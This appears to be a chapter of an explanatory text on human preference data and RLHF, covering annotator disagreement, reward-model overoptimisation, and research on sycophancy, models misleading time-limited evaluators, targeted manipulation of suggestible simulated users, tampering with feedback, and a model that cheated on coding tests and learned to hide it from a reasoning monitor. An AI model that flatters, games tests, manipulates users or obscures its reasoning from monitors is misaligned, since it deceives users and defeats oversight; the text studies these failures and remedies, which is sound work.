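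Agreement also depends on how different the options are. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a person had written one of the two. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. The discussions may have exposed mistakes, or some researchers may have given in.

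### The ceiling on accuracy

The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the same labels, though the true bound may be higher. The study's model reached 65.7%.

Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two people chosen at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A reward model that always predicts the popular answer matches one person's choice with probability $q$, which is higher unless the vote is unanimous or evenly split. If $a$ is the average agreement rate over all pairs, a little algebra shows that the best possible accuracy $m$ at predicting single choices satisfies

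$$a \;\leq\; m \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2a - 1}$$

The ceiling is at the bottom of this range if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and at the top if every pair has a majority of the same size. The range is 71% to 83% for the research reports and 73% to 84% for InstructGPT's training labellers. InstructGPT's reward models, at 72%, may therefore have been close to the ceiling or more than 11 points below it.

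Collecting more labels for each pair narrows this down, because it shows how the votes split. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, has five votes per pair, and on average 74.1% of them go to the majority's choice. The paper uses this as the accuracy of a typical rater, and warns that a model scoring above 78% has probably seen the test data or is being scored against faulty labels. The 74.1% is only about five points above chance, because if all five raters tossed coins, the majority side would still get 69% of the votes on average.

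Collecting more labels per pair also makes the data more reliable. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, though the team usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs. Discarding doubtful labels was not a substitute for collecting more, because low-confidence labels still improved the reward model and leaving out the workers who agreed least didn't help.

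### Why people disagree

Suppose one annotator prefers the editor's careful summary and another prefers her confident one. One of them may have missed an error. Both may have read carefully but want different things from a summary, or they may understand the word "helpful" differently. Or one of them may have had no opinion until asked.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree in two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Leaving aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs and listed the likely causes, allowing several per pair.

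| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Slips belong mostly in the last row, since annotators can miss an error or vary in how seriously they take it. Better working conditions reduce these slips. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), giving annotators guidelines and notes on each task raised the reward model's score by 1.1 points, and letting them use search engines and language models as well raised it by 3.2. This is encouraging for the editor, who lacked time to check.

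Length and format are mostly matters of taste, so checking can't settle them. The experts who compared research reports also agreed less on subjective topics. Their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Differences in interpretation are harder to spot. One request in HelpSteer2 was to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other played along by displaying a command prompt. Annotators who disagreed about these answers may have wanted the same thing from an answer but understood the request differently. Annotators can also interpret their instructions differently. "Helpful" might mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another, and each may apply their own meaning consistently.

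Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes, cause most disagreements. Their figures support this, but not very firmly. They inferred the causes from the answers, and two answers can differ in length even when the annotators disagreed about something else. Three of the researchers also classified the same 50 new examples from each dataset and agreed only moderately, at 0.59 and 0.58 on the scale above.

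### Opinions made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some judgements don't record a preference. They start from survey research in the 1960s, which found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference*, by contrast, is an opinion that someone forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may change with the wording of the question.

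To look for both, they used two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100, and found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM, a set of conversations with chatbots, and in 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is.

One annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and a rating of 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

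The researchers then took 44 cases from PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, and attributed most of the rest to measurement faults, such as a person not reading carefully.

These results cast doubt on less data than the paper's title suggests. The 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so the 57% is not a share of PRISM as a whole. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This fits the overall 20% only if more consistent people supplied most of the pairs, so the 56% probably reflects people with few pairs each. In PluriHarms, when two requests meant the same thing, 71% of people's scores were within 15 points of each other. Both datasets contain scores, whereas most reward models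 train on comparisons. A person whose scores vary by 20 points may still pick the same answer every time if one is clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgements about clear differences in quality are probably sound.

Their most worrying result is that the more consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were random noise, it should not push the verdicts in one direction. A simpler explanation may be that somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a strict annotator will look reliable whether or not the strictness is well considered. Nobody has yet tested whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce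 a better reward model, and the researchers don't claim that it would.

For value-laden questions, then, a sizeable minority of judgements is unstable. How large it is in ordinary comparison data is unknown, because annotators in most datasets never see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to change that with four checks:

- Repeat some items in a later session, to find non-attitudes.
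- Reword some items without changing their meaning, to find constructed preferences.
- Vary the order of the answers, to find people who aren't reading closely.
- Ask several questions about the same value, to find people who interpret it differently.

Developers would drop the judgements that carry no information, and rewrite the question where the wording is at fault. Stiennon and colleagues already took 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, so showing some of those questions to the same labeller again would be a small addition. A labeller who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way would still pass the first three checks.

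### Hidden context and the Borda count

Even people with firm opinions can produce misleading data when developers pool their judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. The editor's haste is also hidden context, because the data doesn't record which summaries she checked.

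They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks options by their *Borda count*, assuming that the data cover all pairs equally and the model can fit any set of scores. The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$.

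Suppose the editor's readers can get a summary as a sentence, a paragraph or a page. Sixty per cent are in a hurry and like the sentence best, then the paragraph, then the page. The other forty per cent want some detail and like the paragraph best, then the page, then the sentence.

| | Against the sentence | Against the paragraph | Against the page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
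| Paragraph | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Page | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these percentages gives scores of about 1.55 for the paragraph, 1.24 for the sentence and 0 for the page. The paragraph scores highest, although most readers put the sentence first. The model predicts that only 42% of readers prefer the sentence to the paragraph, but 60% do. More data won't correct this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the percentages.

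The paragraph may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result depends on things that have little to do with what readers want. If the developers never include page-long summaries, the sentence wins by 60% to 40%. The sentence would also win if the hurried readers all lied and claimed to prefer the page to the paragraph. The averages would then be 60% for the sentence, 50% for the page and 40% for the paragraph.

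A Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that could tell students about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income US students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth +10 to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is worth +1.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

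Pooling does less harm when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, because the reward model then generally still ranks the options by their average value. Annotators' ordinary mistakes may come close to meeting this condition, but a conflict between two groups of readers does not.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a split vote among annotators is a problem depends on why the designers asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide *evidence* about facts, including facts about what the public thinks. Or they can have the *authority* to decide how the system should behave, much as a jury has the authority to decide a verdict.

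| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | Is disagreement noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Usually |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | "Would most people find this offensive?" | No, the split is the finding |
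| Authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | No, and a fair rule has to settle it |

InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Screening applicants this way would make no sense if the labellers were meant to represent the public. In a project from the same year, Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", in which developers model each annotator separately and openly choose whose views should count and in what proportion.

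The labellers' role also affects what the agreement figures mean. If the labellers extend the researchers' judgement, the figure that matters in Stiennon and colleagues' study is the 77% agreement between the two groups. But the researchers' own judgement was inconsistent, as they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If the labellers were supposed to have authority over what counts as a good summary, high agreement with the researchers would prove little, and how the labellers were selected would matter much more. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, so they don't represent any obvious public.

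Coyne's most useful criticism is of projects that mix the roles. If a developer removes annotators for disagreeing with the company and then describes the result as the public's choice, it shifts responsibility onto people who never had any say. Vague instructions also confuse the roles. InstructGPT's labellers had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator could judge this by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators agree so little. This is plausible, and developers could easily test it by giving two groups the same comparisons with different instructions.

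He recommends splitting up the work instead of using one procedure for everything. The editor's publisher might hire fact-checkers to judge accuracy, ask a sample of readers about length, and have its own staff extend its house style.

### Personal models, distributions and "unsure"

A *personalised reward model* gives each person their own scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable $z$ for each user and predicts a reward $\hat{r}(x, y, z)$ in place of $\hat{r}(x, y)$. In the example of the three summaries, such a model could score the one-sentence summary higher for the hurried readers and the paragraph higher for the others. Zhang and colleagues object that earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements, in which researchers decided what people would disagree about and how often. Good results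 on those data show that a method can separate groups that clearly differ, but are little evidence of how much real users would benefit. A personalised model also needs each person's preferences to be stable, and it can't separate the editor's hurried choices from her careful ones, because both come from the same person.

Another remedy keeps one model for everybody but has it predict a distribution of scores for each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on every annotator's vote to predict both an average score and how widely opinions would vary. On MultiPref it predicted people's choices no better than an ordinary reward model, with 66% accuracy for both, but it was better at spotting controversy. Given one pair on which annotators strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, it ranked the disputed pair as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary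 model, which is slightly worse than guessing. Even 62% is too unreliable for deciding which pairs need a second look.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used distributions to make a reward model more cautious. Their data mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness without recording which was which. They tested the model on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

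| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using the pessimistic end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when each answer was scored near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. Scoring this way lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The figures describe the reward model's preferences, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on it to see whether the benefit would carry over. The method also gives a minority something close to a veto, which is more suitable for judging whether an answer is harmful than for judging the length of a summary.

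The easiest change is to let annotators answer "unsure". According to Ghafouri and colleagues, adding a "don't know" option to ordinary surveys changes the results dramatically, so forced choices probably hide many non-attitudes. There is only indirect evidence that the option would improve a reward model. Zhang and colleagues compared their distribution model with an earlier version that ignored ties and the strength of people's preferences. The earlier version was 53% accurate on MultiPref, 13 points below the newer model, though the two also differed in other ways. A tie isn't quite the same as "unsure", since a person can be certain that two answers are equally good. Stiennon and colleagues' low-confidence labels were still useful, so developers would probably do better to ask annotators how sure they are than to let them skip every difficult pair.

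## What happens when a system is trained to win approval

A policy that trains against a reward model can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict the judge, or the judge may be wrong about the work. If $j(x,y)$ is the score the judge herself would give an answer and $r(x,y)$ is its real quality, the error in the predicted score is

$$\hat{r} - r \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat{r} - j)}_{\text{prediction gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(j - r)}_{\text{judgement gap}}$$

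The score $3a + 2c$ that developers fitted to the editor's comparisons has almost no prediction gap, because it reproduces her picks. It has a judgement gap, because she cares only about accuracy and the score also rewards confidence. Ten times as many hurried comparisons would not change that. (Where annotators disagree, $j$ is a blend of their verdicts, but the division still works.)

Both gaps matter more once training starts. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the errors happen to raise its score, and training a policy to score highly will produce both kinds of answer.

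### A large model in place of the judge

Measuring the prediction gap with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and its labels counted as correct by definition, so there was no judgement gap. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

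Their simpler method of optimisation was *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. This moves the output away from the original policy by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains turn into losses. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at $d = 2.5$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 5$.

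| Answers sampled | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

With these invented values, most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and nobody would sample enough answers to lose all of that benefit. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$ and found that it still held.

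Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. It needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given $d$ represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. At equal predicted scores the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Random errors can't explain the fall after the peak. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and are independent, the real share of any gain in predicted score is

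$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If they vary equally, half the apparent gain is real, which is disappointing but harmless. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the policy keeps adding length after it has stopped helping.

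Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more data generally helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. In these experiments the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, because runs with and without it had the same gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *PIRA* (2025) criticises limits on divergence for often leaving possible gains unused.

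Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not eliminate the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

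### How far the data will stretch

Gao and colleagues could not give a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ answers is then, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ allows selection about as strict as taking the best of $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so they can't support a choice stricter than the best of $2M$. Whichever limit is lower determines the largest possible gain $\Delta$:

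$$\Delta \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If $p = 1$ and a developer has 10,000 comparisons, the bound stops rising at $K \approx 9.9$. Optimising further can't improve the result and may exploit the reward model's errors. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from 10,000 to $10^{16}$.

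Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score at each dataset size. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, though the square root fit better for the larger reward models. The trend also held when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

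The reward models may have improved because the larger datasets contained more kinds of question, not because they contained more comparisons. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The researchers also selected among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and they used no human preferences. Still, the practical advice to let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons is sensible, and more specific than Gao and colleagues could offer.

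A reward model's average accuracy over all answers can also hide the errors that matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that performance depends on how accurate the reward model is among the best answers, because optimisation steers the system towards them. A reward model may have good overall accuracy because it easily tells good answers from terrible ones, yet still be useless for choosing between two excellent ones.

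### Fresh labels and more judges

One remedy is to collect new judgements as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did in their 2017 experiments. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with a newly trained reward model, the gold score after reinforcement learning rises by $\beta d \log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while a fourth adds only $0.29\,\beta d$.

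Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at high divergence, but most of the improvement had come by the third. This looks like the slowdown from the logarithm in the formula, although the best version of the experiment restarted the policy each round, which the formula doesn't assume.

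The restart mattered because policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, while those that started again from the supervised model improved in every round. The best reward models were trained on all the judgements collected so far, not just the latest batch. Some overoptimisation remained despite everything the researchers tried.

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging results with labels from a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reported less encouraging results. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task.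 These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs had to pick the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

An ensemble of five reward models did better than a single one, especially if its members came from different pretraining runs. It still failed where all five made the same mistake. Policies trained for factuality wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the assistants overused stock formats. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was little better than using the newest one, though it helped more with larger models.

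Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding judges has a limit. If each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho \right)$$

Averaging does not remove the error that judges share, so with $\rho = 0.5$, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's and a hundred reduce it only to about 50%.

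Developers can't find an error that all the judges share by looking for disagreement among them. If every judge overrates confident summaries by the same amount, their scores will be the same as if confident summaries really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't distinguish these two cases using the scores alone, so they need some outside measure of quality, such as checking the summaries against their sources. Reward models that learn from one editor all inherit her errors, so an ensemble of them can narrow the prediction gap but not the judgement gap.

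### The copied picture

Gao and colleagues name the judgement gap as the main thing their design leaves out. Their example is a robotic hand, from experiments by Christiano and colleagues, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball and won the approval of people watching through a camera. This could happen even if a reward model predicted people's approval correctly.

In 2016, Christiano proposed a condition that would prevent such failures: the judge must be better informed than the learner about what is good. Let $H$ be everything the judge knows and $L$ everything the learner knows, and suppose that $H$ includes $L$. If the judge rates each action at its expected quality, the learner's best prediction of her rating is

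$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid H]\,\big|\, L\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid L]$$

This is the learner's best estimate of the action's quality. The judge can still make mistakes, but the learner can't predict them, so it can raise its expected rating only by choosing better actions.

The condition can fail even when the judge is smarter than the learner. Christiano's example is the copied picture that could fool Eva in the meeting-halfway game, because she can't compare it with every picture there is. The learner knows its own action especially well, because the computation that produced the action is also evidence about it.

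Suppose a polished picture is worth 10 if it is original and 0 if it is copied, and a plain original is worth 6. The judge thinks one polished picture in five is a copy but can't tell which, so she gives every polished picture 8. A learner that can produce polish only by copying gets 8 for a worthless copy and 6 for a plain original. If the judge becomes more suspicious and lowers her rating for polished pictures to 5, this learner will draw plain originals, but so will a learner that could have drawn polished originals worth 10.

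The judge's ratings are reasonable given what she can see, so the problem is not carelessness. Paying judges more or choosing smarter ones helps only if they get the information they were missing.

### Agreeing with the user

Sometimes people judge answers that bear on their own opinions. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five AI assistants from three companies. When a user challenged its answer and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

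To test whether human judgements encourage sycophancy, the researchers labelled about 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset for features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Agreement was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a well-explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic answer nearly half the time. People also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

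Preference training can't be the whole cause of sycophancy. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of it and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. A model may learn it just from training on a lot of polite human conversation.

Later work shows why user ratings are a poor check on sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how 11 models and people responded to accounts of personal conflicts and other situations. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. Participants nevertheless rated these answers as better and trusted the model more, so a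 developer who optimised for those ratings would make the problem worse.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

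OpenAI's explanation came after the fact, and the company had changed several things at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause. Either way, the trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured whether users liked the new version, which was also part of the reward.

### Answers that make judges worse

Flattery concerns opinions, and it can be hard to say whose opinion is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. They judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF.

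After training, the model won approval for more of its answers but was no better at either task. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right (the false positive rate) rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. On the passages, the model had learned to defend wrong answers with consistent-sounding arguments and evidence it had selected or invented. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones passed evaluators' simple checks more often.

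Nobody set out to build a misleading model. The training rewarded answers that seemed right, and it was apparently easier for a model of this size to become convincing than correct. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. A stronger model might gain more from getting the answer right. But current models also do tasks that take a skilled person hours or days, and few evaluators could check that work in ten minutes.

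Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what to expect when the judge sees only part of what happened. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected value of a policy's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its expected value in the eyes of a judge who fills in the missing parts with her beliefs. If $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which she overestimates the behaviour and $E^{-}$ the average amount by which she underestimates it, then

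$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

Even with unlimited data, RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the resulting policy is worse than the best one but looks at least as good to the human teacher, its $E^{+} - E^{-}$ must be larger than the best policy's, so she must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and hides the error messages, so the log looks clean. They call the other result *overjustification*, where the agent gives up something of real value to make its good work visible, for instance by filling the log with details the person would rather not read. In the editor's case, deceptive inflation would be leaving out a finding that contradicts the summary. She won't notice the omission if she hasn't read the article. Overjustification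 would be supporting every sentence with a quotation until the summary is nearly as long as the article.

The result assumes that the judge's beliefs don't adapt to the policy, and it gives no estimate of how large either effect will be. It shows that honest, consistent judges are not enough to prevent the problem. A learner that models what the judge could see may avoid some of the loss, but it would have to infer what she wants from judgements she made under a false impression.

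### When the learner can change the feedback

A learner that talks to its judges can influence them as well as discover their existing errors, and it can treat some judges differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to harmful behaviour. In a therapy-style chat, one of the settings, these users responded well to encouragement of their worst habits, and a trained model told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

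The models learned to pick out these users even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. Suppose manipulation raises the reward by $g$ with a suggestible user and lowers it by $l$ with any other. Manipulating everybody raises the average reward only if $0.02\,g > 0.98\,l$, so $g$ would have to be more than 49 times $l$. Manipulating only the suggestible users raises it for any positive $g$, however rare those users are, as long as some cue in the conversation separates the groups.

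Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find, because the model behaves well with testers who aren't suggestible. Mixing in safety training data or filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The users were language models playing roles the researchers had written, so the study shows what this training can do, but not how often real users reward harmful advice.

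A learner may also be able to influence which goal it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They call the learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it expects to learn.

For example, suppose a machine has to find out whether readers want short or long summaries. If it asks them fairly, the two answers are equally likely. It scores 8 for writing short summaries if the answer is "short" and 4 for writing long ones if the answer is "long", for an average of 6. It could instead slant the survey so that the answer is always "short". That takes effort worth 1 point, so the machine would score 7, and training would favour slanting the survey. Yet always writing short summaries without slanting the survey would be 1 point better,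 whichever kind readers really want. Armstrong and colleagues prove that riggable processes can lead an agent to make choices like this, which are worse by the standard of every goal it might have learned.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the learned reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't affect. One way to achieve this is to have the agent learn what people would have said if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. But somebody has to choose that policy and work out what people would have said.

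A more practical remedy is to collect feedback on actions that the learner doesn't carry out. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call their version *decoupled approval*, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In each situation, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out $a$ but asks the judge about $b$. Suppose carrying out $a$ distorts whatever the judge says by an amount $c(a)$, and her undistorted feedback on $b$ would be $f(b)$. The average update to the policy is then

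$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(b) + c(a))\,\nabla \log \pi(b)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(b)\,\nabla \log \pi(b)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(b)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. The distortion therefore disappears on average, and the learner gets no reward for tampering. If developers had instead asked for feedback on the action the learner carried out, actions that inflated the feedback would have become more likely.

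Decoupling works if the distortion is the same whatever action the judge is asked about. A robot that covers a camera, or a program that overwrites its own ratings, may cause that kind of distortion. A persuasive answer does not, because the judge has to read $b$ to rate it, and $b$ can mislead her whether or not anyone acts on it. Decoupling would therefore not help Wen and colleagues' evaluators. It might help the simulated addict a little, if somebody else rated the advice before it was sent.

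### Showing the judge how it was done

Christiano proposed solving the problem of the copied picture by letting the judge see how the learner made it. If the learner had looked at a particular painting while drawing, developers could tell the judge which one. He hoped the same approach would work for answers that exploit a judge's biases, since she is less likely to fall for a trick that has been explained to her.

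He also saw two difficulties. First, the learner may have memorised the painting in its weights, so it never looks the painting up and there is no such step to report. Developers could train it to explain its work, for instance by pointing out similarities to pictures in its training data. The second difficulty is that a helpful explanation sometimes lowers the rating, so training for high ratings can reward the learner for leaving out facts the judge needs.

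Researchers can now test this with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. This strongly supports Christiano's idea, which worked here even with a judge less capable than the learner. But when the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

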